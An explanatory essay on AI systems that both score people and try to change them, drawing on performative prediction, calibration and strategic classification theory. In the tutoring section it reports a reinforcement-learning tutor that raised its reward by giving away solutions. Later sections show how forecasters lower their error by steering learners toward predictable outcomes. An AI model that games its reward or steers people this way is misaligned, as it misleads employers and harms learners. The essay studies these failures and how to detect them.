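# Separating assessment from intervention when AI both scores people and influences them

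## Systems that both judge people and try to change them

Some AI systems both judge people and influence them. A chatbot estimates whether its user is a child and changes its replies. A workplace tool rates a customer-service worker's empathy and sends the worker advice during the conversation. Combining the two jobs is convenient because good help depends on knowing the person, and schoolteachers have always done both. But it also makes the system's performance harder to measure, because a good record may come from judging people well, from helping them, or from changing them until its judgements look right. Auditing, examining and medicine have long had rules that give the two jobs to different people, and AI researchers have begun to look for equivalents.

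In an invented example, an AI tutor teaches a course and also certifies who has passed it. Of 1,000 learners, 600 finish with the skill that the certificate stands for. The tutor's test passes 80% of the learners who have the skill and 10% of those who lack it, so the pass rate is 52%. A year later the pass rate is 59%. Three quite different changes could each have produced this rise.

| | Learners with the skill | Passes among them | Passes among the rest | Pass rate | Certificate holders who have the skill |
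|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | 480 | 40 | 52% | 92% |
| Better teaching | 700 | 560 | 30 | 59% | 95% |
| Better measurement | 600 | 570 | 20 | 59% | 97% |
| Movement in the score alone | 600 | 480 | 110 | 59% | 81% |

Better teaching gives 100 more learners the skill. Better measurement doesn't change what learners can do, but fewer skilled learners wrongly fail the test. When scores rise without either improvement, the tutor may have revealed which questions come up or drilled the wording of model answers, and 70 more learners pass without the skill. An employer who trusts the certificate is then worse off, and this can't be detected from the pass rate, so someone has to find out by other means who can do the work.

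Assessment means producing a score, class or forecast about a person. Intervention means any action meant to change what a person does, believes, knows or receives, including a lesson, a nudge, or the grant or refusal of a loan. The assessor is the system, or part of a system, that assesses, and the intervener is the system or part that intervenes; the tutor is both. The criterion is the later evidence used to check a score, such as an exam result or a diagnosis.

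Experiments show that a score can stop reflecting the skill it is meant to measure. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a language model as a tutor by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A second language model played the pupil. In one version, the reward for the lesson's outcome was how often the pupil could solve the problem afterwards, with the conversation still available. The pupil's solve rate rose by 36.2 percentage points, but the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3% before training. With a heavy penalty for conversations that AI judges rejected as poor teaching, the tutor gave away the solution in only 5.4% of conversations, and the gain in solve rate fell to 21.2 points.

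Human students show that result too, not just simulated pupils, which can copy an answer in their context. KQED reported on a trial in which students who practised with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than students working alone, then scored 17% worse on a test of the topic. A version that gave hints and withheld answers raised practice scores by 127%, yet its users did no better on the test than the students who had practised unaided. *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a similar pattern among more than 26,000 Chinese high school students. The hint-giving tutor is the more instructive case because, even though it withheld answers, a certificate based on its practice scores would have badly overstated what its users had learned.

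### Three kinds of product that do both jobs

OpenAI (2025) has launched a course similar to the imaginary tutor. AI Foundations runs inside ChatGPT, which the company describes as "the tutor, the practice space, and the feedback loop", and learners who complete it earn a certification of job-ready AI skills. OpenAI wants to certify 10 million Americans by 2030. The testing organisation ETS, the course platform Coursera and the credential service Credly help with standards. Learners at invited companies and universities can take courses and assessments through an app in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's help page, some of the assessments are role-plays that may return a score with an AI-written summary of feedback. OpenAI's product page suggests asking the app for a two-week learning plan and a "certificate readiness checklist" with criteria for passing. Unlike the imaginary tutor, the course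 has outside partners, but an employer would most like to see how certificate holders do on a test that played no part in the course.

ChatGPT also assesses users who haven't asked to be assessed. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the general topics of conversation, the hours of use and the age of the account. If the estimate is "under 18", ChatGPT switches to a version for teenagers, with less sensitive content and no advertising. OpenAI updates these estimates over time, so a change in what ChatGPT will discuss could alter the conversation topics used for the next estimate. The effect may well be small, since the hours of use and the account's age would stay much the same.

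Distress is harder to judge than age. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to recognise signs of suicidal or violent intent that build up over a conversation, and to respond by calming the exchange, withholding harmful details or pointing to help. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI measured how often the model gave the intended reply in conversations that imitated high-risk situations, so the result does not show how accurately ChatGPT judges the distress of real users or whether those users fare better afterwards.

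Workplace software combines assessment and influence most closely. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) reports that real-time coaching for customer-service staff became generally available on June 30, 2026. Supervisors choose qualities such as empathy or greeting etiquette, and the software scores each conversation against questions about them. Microsoft's *Configure quality and coaching skills* explains that supervisors also label score ranges as critical, warning or normal and decide which ranges trigger a coaching nudge to the worker during the conversation.

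In an example from Microsoft's *Configure the Quality Assurance Agent*, a conversation scores 100 on communication, accountability and resourcefulness but 30 on empathy, for an overall score of 82.5. If the empathy score rose to 70 after a nudge, the overall score would rise to 92.5. The worker might have started to listen more carefully, or might have typed a sympathetic phrase because the software prompted it. Microsoft's *Use quality and coaching skills* describes a record that shows the score's trend alongside a transcript with the nudges in place, so supervisors can at least see when the coaching came. The customer's own opinion, collected separately, would be a better criterion than the score.

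Companies sometimes say that a tool is only for coaching when it also assesses people. Burger King told the Associated Press that its headset assistant, which tracks polite phrases, was "not about scoring individuals" (Fortune, 2026). Tracking the phrases is assessment in the sense used here, whatever managers do with the result.

### Predictions that change what they predict

An assessment is often a forecast, and people act on forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. In the first, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, the doctors replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient dies. That prediction may be self-fulfilling, meaning that it helped to cause the outcome that seems to confirm it. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, the staff arrange extra follow-up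 care, and the patient stays well. This prediction is self-negating, and it looks like a mistake when compared with the outcome.

Anyone who grades these models by comparing forecasts with outcomes will therefore mark up the death forecast and mark down the readmission forecast. Kim (2026), in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, concludes more generally that a helpful intervention can lower the agreement between prediction and outcome while a harmful one raises it. The tutor has the same problem. If it expects a learner to fail and gives extra lessons, the learner's success will count against its forecast. If it instead sets easier work that never reaches the level of the exam, the learner's failure will count in the forecast's favour.

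A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction was. If a model forecasts a probability *p* that a learner will pass, the squared loss is (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For a forecast of 0.8, the loss is 0.04 if the learner passes and 0.64 if the learner fails. The expected loss over a whole population is the model's risk. Ordinary machine learning aims to make this risk small, assuming that the population stays the same. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the theory that drops this assumption.

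A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the learners it gives an 80% chance of passing do pass, and likewise at every other level. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If 60% of a class passes, a tutor that gives every learner a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which learners are more likely to pass. Calibration also doesn't reveal whether the tutor influenced the results. Suppose a learner's true chance of passing is 50%. A correct forecast of 0.5 has a squared loss of 0.25. If the tutor's actions raise that chance to 95%, a correct forecast has an expected loss of about 0.05, and the same is true if they lower it to 5%. The loss falls whenever people become more predictable, in either direction, and it is usually easier to make a learner fail than pass.

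A causal diagram helps track such routes. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effect. For the tutor, one arrow runs from skill to the test score and another from skill to the result of an outside exam. If the tutor leaks questions, an arrow runs from the leak to the test score but not to skill. If the tutor shows learners their scores, another path runs from the score to how hard they study, and from there to skill and the exam result.

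The diagram also shows the difference between observing a variable and setting it. Suppose nine in ten learners who score 80 pass the outside exam. Writing "80" on a learner's record would not necessarily give that learner a 90% chance of passing. An observed score of 80 is evidence of the skill that produced it, but setting the score to 80 by hand removes the arrow from skill to score. The score can then affect whether the learner passes only through the arrows that lead out of it. The usual notation is P(pass | score = 80) for observing and P(pass | do(score = 80)) for setting. If the tutor keeps every score sealed and nobody acts on it, no arrows lead out, and the second quantity is just the pass rate of the whole class.

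### What can be separated

Separating assessment from intervention can mean giving the assessor and the intervener different training objectives, information, or authority, or judging them against different evidence. A system can do any of these without the others, which is one reason to examine any claim that the roles are separate.

An objective is the quantity that training increases or decreases. In the experiment by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, the pupil's test result was part of the tutor's reward, so training favoured anything that raised the result, including leaking answers. With separate objectives, developers would train the assessor for accuracy and the intervener for some benefit that the assessor's score does not define. OpenAI has taken a small step in this direction in its safety work. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short notes about earlier warning signs, and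 OpenAI makes them available to ChatGPT in later conversations where they are relevant.

Separate information means that each part receives only what its own job requires. OpenAI says its certification app passes progress and assessment data to Coursera but withholds users' chat history and saved memories. This protects privacy but does little for the integrity of a test. A tutor that knows the questions can teach to them, and an examiner who has read the tutor's opinion of a learner may mark accordingly.

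ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature limits the authority of automated monitoring, meaning its power to make something happen. The feature lets adults name a person whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), automated monitoring picks out the conversation, but trained staff decide whether to send the alert. The separation is incomplete because ChatGPT tells the user that an alert is possible, and urges the user to get in touch with the contact, before the reviewers decide. Microsoft's limit on authority is weaker because it is an instruction that a manager can ignore. Microsoft tells customers not to use its coaching scores for decisions about pay or employment and makes the customers responsible for complying with the law.

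The last kind concerns the evidence used to check a system. An adult whom ChatGPT has taken for a teenager can show a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI then receives the date of birth or an age estimate, but never the document. A date of birth is excellent evidence because ChatGPT's behaviour can't affect it. However, adults have a reason to contest a wrong classification, while a fifteen-year-old taken for an adult has good reason to keep quiet, so the checks will reveal far more adults mistaken for teenagers than teenagers mistaken for adults.

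Better evidence does not by itself fix a bad objective. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tested the simulated pupil on a new variant of the problem and hid everything the tutor had said, so that a leaked answer no longer helped. They also withheld the reward from any lesson in which the tutor made a factual error or gave away the solution. When they dropped those two rules but kept the stricter test, the tutor gave away solutions in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% under the full method. The pupil's measured gain was almost the same (0.23 compared with 0.25, where 1 would mean all the improvement still possible). Each figure comes from one training run of a small model, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. Without the two rules, giving away the solution neither raised nor lowered the reward, so training did not discourage it.

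All four kinds of separation leave one channel open, because a score that people can see also influences them. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 US student loan borrowers. They tested messages telling borrowers that they could view their FICO score, a widely used measure of creditworthiness. The messages were quarterly emails about logging on to the lender's website, according to NBER's *Borrowers Aware of FICO Scores Are Less Likely to Be Over-due* (2019). Borrowers who received them made fewer late payments, and their scores went up. Because the researchers controlled who received the messages, the result can be attributed to the messages rather than to careful borrowers checking their scores.

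The effect in that case was good, and nobody had trained the score to produce it. A firewall is a rule or mechanism that stops information, money or authority from passing between two roles, but no firewall can stop a published score from having effects. A learner who passes the tutor's test may stop studying, and one who fails may work harder or give up, even if the examiner and the teacher have never communicated. A designer can still keep the stages distinct. As Kim points out, a system can generate a prediction without showing it, show it without acting on it, or use it to choose an intervention, and comparing these conditions shows how much each step contributed to the later agreement between prediction and outcome. For the tutor, that would mean sealing the scores of some randomly chosen learners until after the outside exam.

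## How a prediction changes the outcome it predicts

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. A forecast published with enough authority and reach would change how people behaved, and so change the outcome. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Morgenstern thought that this separated predictions about society from predictions about nature. Forecasting rain doesn't affect whether it rains, but a learner told they will probably fail may stop studying. If Morgenstern was right, an AI tutor that tells learners their chances of passing could be correct only by luck.

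### A public forecast can still come true

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in a joint paper, and Herbert Simon answered him in a separate one. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. A sealed test score is a private prediction in this sense. They asked when a public prediction would still come true.

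Let *R*(*q*) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster announces *q*, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if *R*(*q*) = *q*. Simon's argument can be drawn in a square, with the announced forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal. The curve for *R* starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast matches the outcome it helps to produce.

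Suppose the tutor announces a pass probability *q*, and the learner then passes with probability 0.1 + 0.8*q* (the numbers are invented). A learner who hears "0" has a 10% chance of passing, and one who hears "1" has a 90% chance. The only correct announcement is 0.5, the solution to *q* = 0.1 + 0.8*q*, because half the learners who hear it pass. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) mentions the same mechanism in exams, where a poor forecast may discourage a student from studying and so lower the grade.

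The argument fails if *R* jumps, and jumps are common because institutions act on cut-offs. If the tutor gave extra lessons only to students with a forecast below 0.5, the curve could jump across the diagonal without touching it. The argument also shows only that a correct forecast exists, not how to find one when the forecaster doesn't know *R*.

### Stable models and optimal models

Machine-learning researchers had mostly ignored the problem until Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded the field with a paper that named it "performative prediction". Performativity is the causal effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. The paper's main tool is the distribution map D(θ), where θ is the set of parameters that determine a model's predictions. D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that would arise if developers deployed the model with parameters θ. Without performativity,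 D(θ) would be the same for every θ. In the tutor example, θ is the announcement *q*, and D(*q*) is a class in which a share 0.1 + 0.8*q* of the learners pass.

Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on data from D. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The model appears twice because it makes the predictions and also shapes the data. With squared loss and a pass probability of *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*q*, the tutor's performative risk is

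PR(*q*) = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = 0.1 + 0.6*q*(1 − *q*).

This equals 0.25 at *q* = 0.5 and 0.1 at *q* = 0 or *q* = 1, so the only correct forecast, *q* = 0.5, has the largest error.

Splitting the squared error differently shows why. It equals *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how uncertain the result is, plus (*q* − *p*)², which measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. Announcing 0.5 gives 0.25 + 0 = 0.25, while announcing 0 gives 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. The forecast of 0 is slightly wrong, since one learner in ten passes, but announcing it makes the results much easier to predict.

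"The best model" can therefore mean two things. A performatively stable model has the lowest risk of all models on the data that it produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models. The tutor's stable forecast is 0.5, and its optimal forecasts are 0 and 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces give no reason to replace it, even when another model would do better once deployed.

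"Optimal" here refers only to prediction error. In a class of 1,000, 100 students pass if the announced prediction is 0, and 900 pass if it is 1.

### What retraining does

When a deployed model becomes less accurate, developers usually retrain it on recent data. Suppose the tutor first announces 0.9. Then 82% of learners pass, so the retrained tutor announces 0.82. Now 75.6% pass, and the next version announces 0.756. After ten rounds of retraining, the announcement is about 0.54, and it keeps moving towards 0.5.

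Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved when retraining settles down in this way. Their condition involves three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. The theory measures this movement by the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of people moved times the distance they move.
- The strong convexity γ describes how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters move away from their best value.
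- The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of the parameters, can change when the data change.

A change in the model shifts the data by at most ε times as much, and that shift moves the best-fitting model by at most β/γ times the size of the shift. If εβ/γ is less than 1 (usually written ε < γ/β), each round of retraining changes the model less than the last, and the process converges to a single stable model. For the tutor, ε is 0.8 and both γ and β are 2, so the distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth in each round.

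The tutor's error rises throughout the convergence, from 0.154 when the tutor announces 0.9 to about 0.249 after ten rounds. Each new version fits the latest data better than the version before it but does worse once deployed.

Miller and colleagues showed that for any ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges, but the stable model can have the highest performative risk of all. In the tutor example, these thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the tutor's sensitivity of 0.8 falls between them. When ε is below the lower threshold and a further condition holds, performative risk has a single valley, so a developer who keeps making small improvements will reach the lowest risk. The tutor example meets that further condition.

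Developers could instead minimise the error observed after deployment, by trying slightly different announcements on successive classes and keeping whichever gives the lower error. If they start at 0.6, the error is 0.244. At 0.65 it is 0.2365, so they move up, and further trials take them to 1. If they start at 0.4, the same procedure takes them to 0. An arbitrary starting point therefore determines whether most learners pass or fail.

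A developer can also find the model with the lowest error after deployment faster by modelling the tutor's influence. Miller and colleagues proposed a two-stage method that deploys randomly chosen models to estimate how the data respond, then uses that estimate to compute the best model. In their simulation of bank lending, where applicants change their features to get loans, the method was more accurate than retraining and needed only a few thousand samples. For the tutor, it would mean announcing random probabilities, estimating the line 0.1 + 0.8*q*, and choosing one of its ends. A system that learned its own influence this well would make predictions with lower error, but they would be less useful to an employer.

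### Learning and steering

Performative risk combines two ways of lowering error, and a little algebra separates them. Let φ be the model in use now, so that D(φ) describes people as they currently are. Adding and subtracting Risk(θ, D(φ)) gives

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The learning term, Risk(θ, D(φ)), measures how well the new model would predict people if they stayed as they are. The steering term, in brackets, measures how much the new model's error changes because its deployment changes people. A negative steering term means people have become easier for that model to predict.

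Suppose the tutor has been announcing 0.5, so half its learners pass. An announcement of 0 has a learning term of 0.5 on these data, because it is completely wrong about the half who pass. If the tutor switches to announcing 0, the pass rate falls to 10% and the error to 0.1, so the steering term is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The results for other announcements are as follows.

| Announced chance | Learners who then pass | Learning term | Steering term | Error after deployment |
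|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 30% | 0.31 | −0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 70% | 0.31 | −0.10 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 |

If *d* is the forecast's distance from 0.5, the learning term is 0.25 + *d*² and the steering term is −1.6*d*². The coefficient 1.6 is twice 0.8, the slope linking the announcement to the pass rate. In this example, moving away from the correct forecast reduces the total loss whenever the slope exceeds one half.

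When a forecast has a weaker influence, minimizing error no longer pushes it to the extremes but may still distort it. If learners passed with probability 0.42 + 0.3*q*, where *q* is the tutor's forecast, the correct forecast would be 0.6, but the error after deployment would be lowest at 0.675. The error would fall only from 0.24 to about 0.238, yet a developer who relied on error alone would end up with a tutor that overstates its learners' chances by about five percentage points.

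A forecast can steer outcomes without changing their average. Miller and colleagues give a case in which the average stays fixed and the spread grows with the forecast. Suppose a class always averages 60 marks, and the standard deviation of its marks is half of whatever mark the tutor forecasts. A forecast of 60 is right on average and has an expected squared error of 900. A forecast of 48 is 12 marks too low, but its expected squared error is only 720 because the marks are less scattered. An auditor who checked only whether the tutor had changed the average mark would miss this.

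The split between learning and steering also depends on the baseline. If the tutor has already been announcing 0 for years, its current learners pass 10% of the time. With those learners as the baseline, announcing 0 has a learning term of 0.1 and a steering term of 0, so the tutor appears to be a good forecaster of weak students. Detecting the steering requires data on how learners performed before the tutor influenced them, or on similar learners who never heard its forecasts.

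### Performative power limits the gain from steering

A tutor that can barely move its learners has little to gain from steering. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this into a measure for digital platforms, partly because competition authorities struggle to define online markets. Let *z*(*u*) be person *u*'s data now, and let *z*_f(*u*) be the data that the same person would have if the firm took action *f*. The firm's performative power is

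P = the largest value, over all actions *f* open to the firm, of the average over people *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_f(*u*))].

E stands for the expected value, and "dist" is a distance that the investigator chooses, such as the difference in minutes spent watching a kind of video. The investigator doesn't need to know what the firm wants to use this definition. Measuring the effect of any single action gives a lower bound on P.

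For the tutor, a change between pass and fail counts as a distance of 1, and we assume that a higher forecast never turns a pass into a fail. Starting from 0.5, announcing 0 makes 40 in every 100 learners fail who would have passed, and announcing 1 makes 40 pass who would have failed. No announcement changes more than 40 results in every 100, so P = 0.4.

Multiplying the power P by the Lipschitz constant L gives a limit on how much steering can lower the error. L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For a fixed announcement *q*, the squared loss is *q*² after a fail and (1 − *q*)² after a pass. These differ by at most 1, so L = 1. Any new announcement moves the data by at most P, so the limit is L × P = 0.4. Announcing 0 reaches this limit, but it also raises the learning term from 0.25 to 0.5, so the tutor's error falls by only 0.15 overall.

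Hardt and colleagues prove a more general result. A model trained in the ordinary way on past data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the lowest possible. The factor is 4 because the past data may come from an older model than the one now in use, so the proof allows for two shifts of up to 2P each. The tutor's bound of 1.6 is useless because a squared loss on this scale never exceeds 1. The bound is informative when P is close to zero, where it implies that a firm with almost no power has almost nothing to gain from anticipating its own influence.

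Power also depends on which actions the system can take. If the tutor could announce only values between 0.4 and 0.6, P would fall from 0.4 to 0.08. A designer who can't remove the reward for steering can at least restrict the actions the system could use to steer.

Competition can reduce power too. Hardt and colleagues studied a simplified market in which people change their features to win a favourable classification. They found that a monopoly has the most power when it can personalise its decisions, and that two firms with interchangeable services can have none. A tutor might keep its power despite competition, because an enrolled learner hears only one tutor's forecast. If the developers grade the tutor only on its own learners, its power over them is still 0.4 however many rivals it has.

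### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Checking calibration might be a safeguard. If a tutor announces a 0% chance of passing and 10% of learners pass, a simple check would show that the tutor is not calibrated. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, examined how much protection such checks offer when forecasts affect outcomes.

Perdomo first proved that a forecaster can always achieve calibration to any desired accuracy, given enough data, even when the response to the forecast has jumps. The proof goes further than the 1954 argument because it supplies a method. One suitable algorithm, K29, records past forecasts and results. For each new person, it adds up the errors of earlier forecasts, giving more weight to similar people and similar forecasts. If past forecasts near 1 were too low, it forecasts 1. If past forecasts near 0 were too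 high, it forecasts 0. Otherwise it searches for a value at which the weighted errors cancel out. After *n* rounds, the forecaster has *n* slightly different rules, and it picks one at random for each later person. The remaining calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

The guarantee can also cover many groups at once, which is called multicalibration. A tutor could be calibrated for the whole class and also for evening learners, learners retaking the course and learners with low earlier marks.

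Perdomo then showed that such forecasts may be worthless as predictions. Suppose the chance of a pass is always 0.01 above the forecast when the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it when the forecast is higher, so that no single forecast is ever correct. A forecaster that announces 0.5 half the time and a value very slightly above 0.5 the rest of the time is still as close to perfectly calibrated as anyone could want, because the two errors almost cancel. But these forecasts hardly vary, so they explain none of the variation in who passes. Their squared error is about 0.25, essentially the worst possible, whereas announcing 0 or 1 would have reduced it to 0.01.

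The tutor's forecast of 0.5 in the main example has the same flaw. It is exactly calibrated, but it explains none of the variation in outcomes and has the highest error of any forecast the tutor could announce. A better model could improve on a tutor that only gives everyone the class average, but here the forecast itself creates part of the uncertainty. Perdomo points out that the outcomes look as if they had been drawn from the forecaster's probabilities, so an observer could easily mistake the forecaster for an excellent predictor with no influence on the outcomes.

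Perdomo concludes that a good predictor in these settings must actively steer outcomes. That follows if the aim is low error, but low error is a poor aim for a system that issues certificates, because it favours announcing 0 as much as announcing 1. Perdomo also notes that developers can choose a loss that rewards a particular outcome. If the tutor's loss were 1 for each fail and 0 for each pass, announcing 1 would give an average loss of 0.1 and announcing 0 would give 0.9, so the tutor would encourage its learners by announcing 1. But that announcement would be an intervention, and it would overstate every learner's chance of passing by ten percentage points. An employer who wanted an honest forecast would have to get it from another source or from an assessor whose scoring rule removes the gain from steering.

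### How far the theory reaches

The results so far show what can happen when predictions affect outcomes, but not how often it happens, because researchers have seldom observed a distribution map. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* and knew of no study that had recorded a real distribution map by deploying a series of models. Such a study would be slow and expensive, might be unethical, and would cover only the models it deployed. Most experiments instead take a real dataset and add an assumed rule for how people react. The tutor's 0.1 + 0.8*q* is an assumption of the same kind, and the slope for real learners could well be below one half, the value above which extreme predictions score better.

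The same gap makes optimal models hard to recognise. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can use data from one deployment to confirm that a model is stable, but would need to know how every alternative would perform on the data it would produce to confirm that the model is optimal. A theorem limits the distance between stable and optimal models to 2Lε/γ, so when influence is weak a developer can retrain and expect to land near the optimum. For the tutor this limit is 0.8, which is too large to rule out any forecast, because both ends of the scale are within 0.5 of the stable one.

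The standard theory also assumes that people respond to a model's exact parameters, although most people see only its output. A narrower version, outcome performativity, suits the tutor better. It assumes that a forecast changes only the outcome of the person it concerns, not their earlier record. This assumption fails if the tutor has limited time, since extra lessons for one learner may mean fewer for another.

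The basic distribution map describes a population that has finished adapting, and researchers have extended it to cover gradual change. Suppose that each term the pass rate moves only a quarter of the way towards its final level. If the tutor switches from announcing 0.5 to announcing 0, the pass rate falls to 40% in the first term, then to about 33%, 27% and 23%. The error of announcing 0 equals the pass rate, so it stays above the correct forecast's error of 0.25 for three terms and drops below it in the fourth. Short trials can therefore miss the reward for steering. A developer who tested the change for one term would reject it, whereas a system trained on long-run error would adopt it.

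Trials on a small group can also mislead developers when a model's predictions change people's behaviour. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model trained on a sample will work for a whole population when its predictions affect one or both. In the worst case, the predictions are self-fulfilling in the sample but self-defeating in the population, so the developers see excellent results until they release the model. The paper proves limits on the resulting error that depend partly on the share of people in the sample who changed their behaviour because of the predictions.

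Rodemann and colleagues illustrated these limits with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. In their example, job centres use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, which helps people find work. The more people the job centres trained because of the predictions, the weaker the guarantee that results from the sample would hold elsewhere. These are worst-case limits, so the actual error could be much smaller. But they suggest that the more a tutor's forecasts change the pupils in the school where it is on trial, the less its record there can guarantee about how it will do in other schools.

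## How people adapt to a score, and what a coaching scorer adds

So far, the tutor's learners have reacted to forecasts according to an invented formula. Computer scientists have a fuller account of one common case, in which people know how a score works and want a good one. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office could use the number of books to predict success. But once parents know this, they can raise the number by filling an attic with unread books. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) used this example to introduce a model that treats scoring as a game with two steps.

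### The pass mark as a game

The scorer moves first and publishes a rule. Each person then decides whether to change their features, meaning the facts about them that the rule uses. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if someone with features *x* passes and 0 if they fail, and let *c*(*x*, *x*′) be the cost of changing from *x* to *x*′. In the version of the game used by Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, each person makes the best response:

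Δ(*x*) = the *x*′ that maximises *f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′)

Passing is worth 1, so someone who would fail makes the lowest-cost change that lets them pass, provided that the cost is less than 1. Everyone else stays as they are. The scorer's objective is to make decisions that match what people were like before they changed anything. Its average error after people respond is a performative risk, but here the response follows from costs and benefits. Milli and colleagues concede that real people seldom calculate this carefully.

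Suppose the tutor's pass mark is 60, and learners who would score 60 or more without any special effort have the skill. Learners can game the test by memorising model answers, which takes 0.05 units of effort per point, or they can study, which takes 0.08. Each learner will spend up to 1 unit of effort to pass. (The numbers are invented.) Gaming can add up to 20 points, so everyone from 40 up can pass. Studying can add only 12.5 points, so everyone from 47.5 up can pass that way. Gaming always takes less effort, so learners who care only about the certificate will game the test even if they would have been willing to study for it.

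The tutor can respond by raising the pass mark to 80. Gaming now works only for people who would otherwise score at least 60, which shuts out everyone who lacks the skill. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this step for rules that add up weighted features. If the scorer raises the cut-off by exactly the number of points people can add to their scores, it makes the same decisions as it would have made with the old cut-off if nobody had reacted.

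However, a learner who starts at 65 must now put 0.75 units of effort into memorising answers to prove a skill they already have. If they refuse to game the test, studying for the extra 15 points would take 1.2 units, so they give up. Milli and colleagues call the average effort that qualified people need to pass the "social burden". The possible pass marks compare as follows for 1,000 learners spread evenly between 0 and 100.

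| Pass mark | Lowest starting score that can pass by gaming | Unqualified learners who pass | Qualified learners who fail | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 80 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 70 | 0 | 100 | 0.56 |

Milli and colleagues prove that any rule more accurate than the naive one also imposes a higher burden, as long as larger improvements cost people more. A mark of 90 is less accurate than 80 and imposes a higher burden, so the choice is between 60 and 80, and it depends on how much harm an unqualified certificate holder could do. The burden can also fall unevenly. If some learners can't afford coaching books and each point costs them 0.10, a mark of 80 excludes the qualified ones who start below 70. Milli and colleagues show that such gaps between groups widen as the institution becomes more accurate, and illustrate this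 with FICO credit data.

### Gaming and improvement

The original game counts every response as gaming, which means raising one's score without improving the quality the scorer wants to measure. But some people respond to a test by learning the subject. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) made this distinction precise. Suppose a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, so applicants start contributing more. If contributing makes people better programmers, these applicants have improved. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, only the applicants' scores have changed. The company's records of past applicants could look the same in both cases.

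The paper defines the improvement that a rule *f* produces as

I(*f*) = average quality after people respond to *f* − average quality before.

The rule encourages improvement if I(*f*) is positive and gaming otherwise. Because I(*f*) is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if many people game it.

Miller and colleagues then proved that designing such rules requires causal knowledge. Suppose a procedure takes data and a measure of how hard each feature is to change, and either returns a rule that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. It could be run on two causally linked variables, such as contributions and skill, with the difficulty set so that people can change only their contributions. If the procedure finds a rule that raises skill, contributions must cause skill. If it finds none, skill must cause contributions. Repeating this for every linked pair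 would reveal which variable causes the other, which data from passive observation generally can't do. The tutor's developers would therefore need an experiment, or outside knowledge, to learn whether practising a type of question builds the skill or only raises the score.

A feature can encourage people to build a skill even if it doesn't cause that skill. A test score doesn't cause skill, for example, but a test can encourage people to study if studying is the easiest way to score well. Choosing features therefore requires considering how much effort each way of raising the score takes, as well as whether each feature causes the skill.

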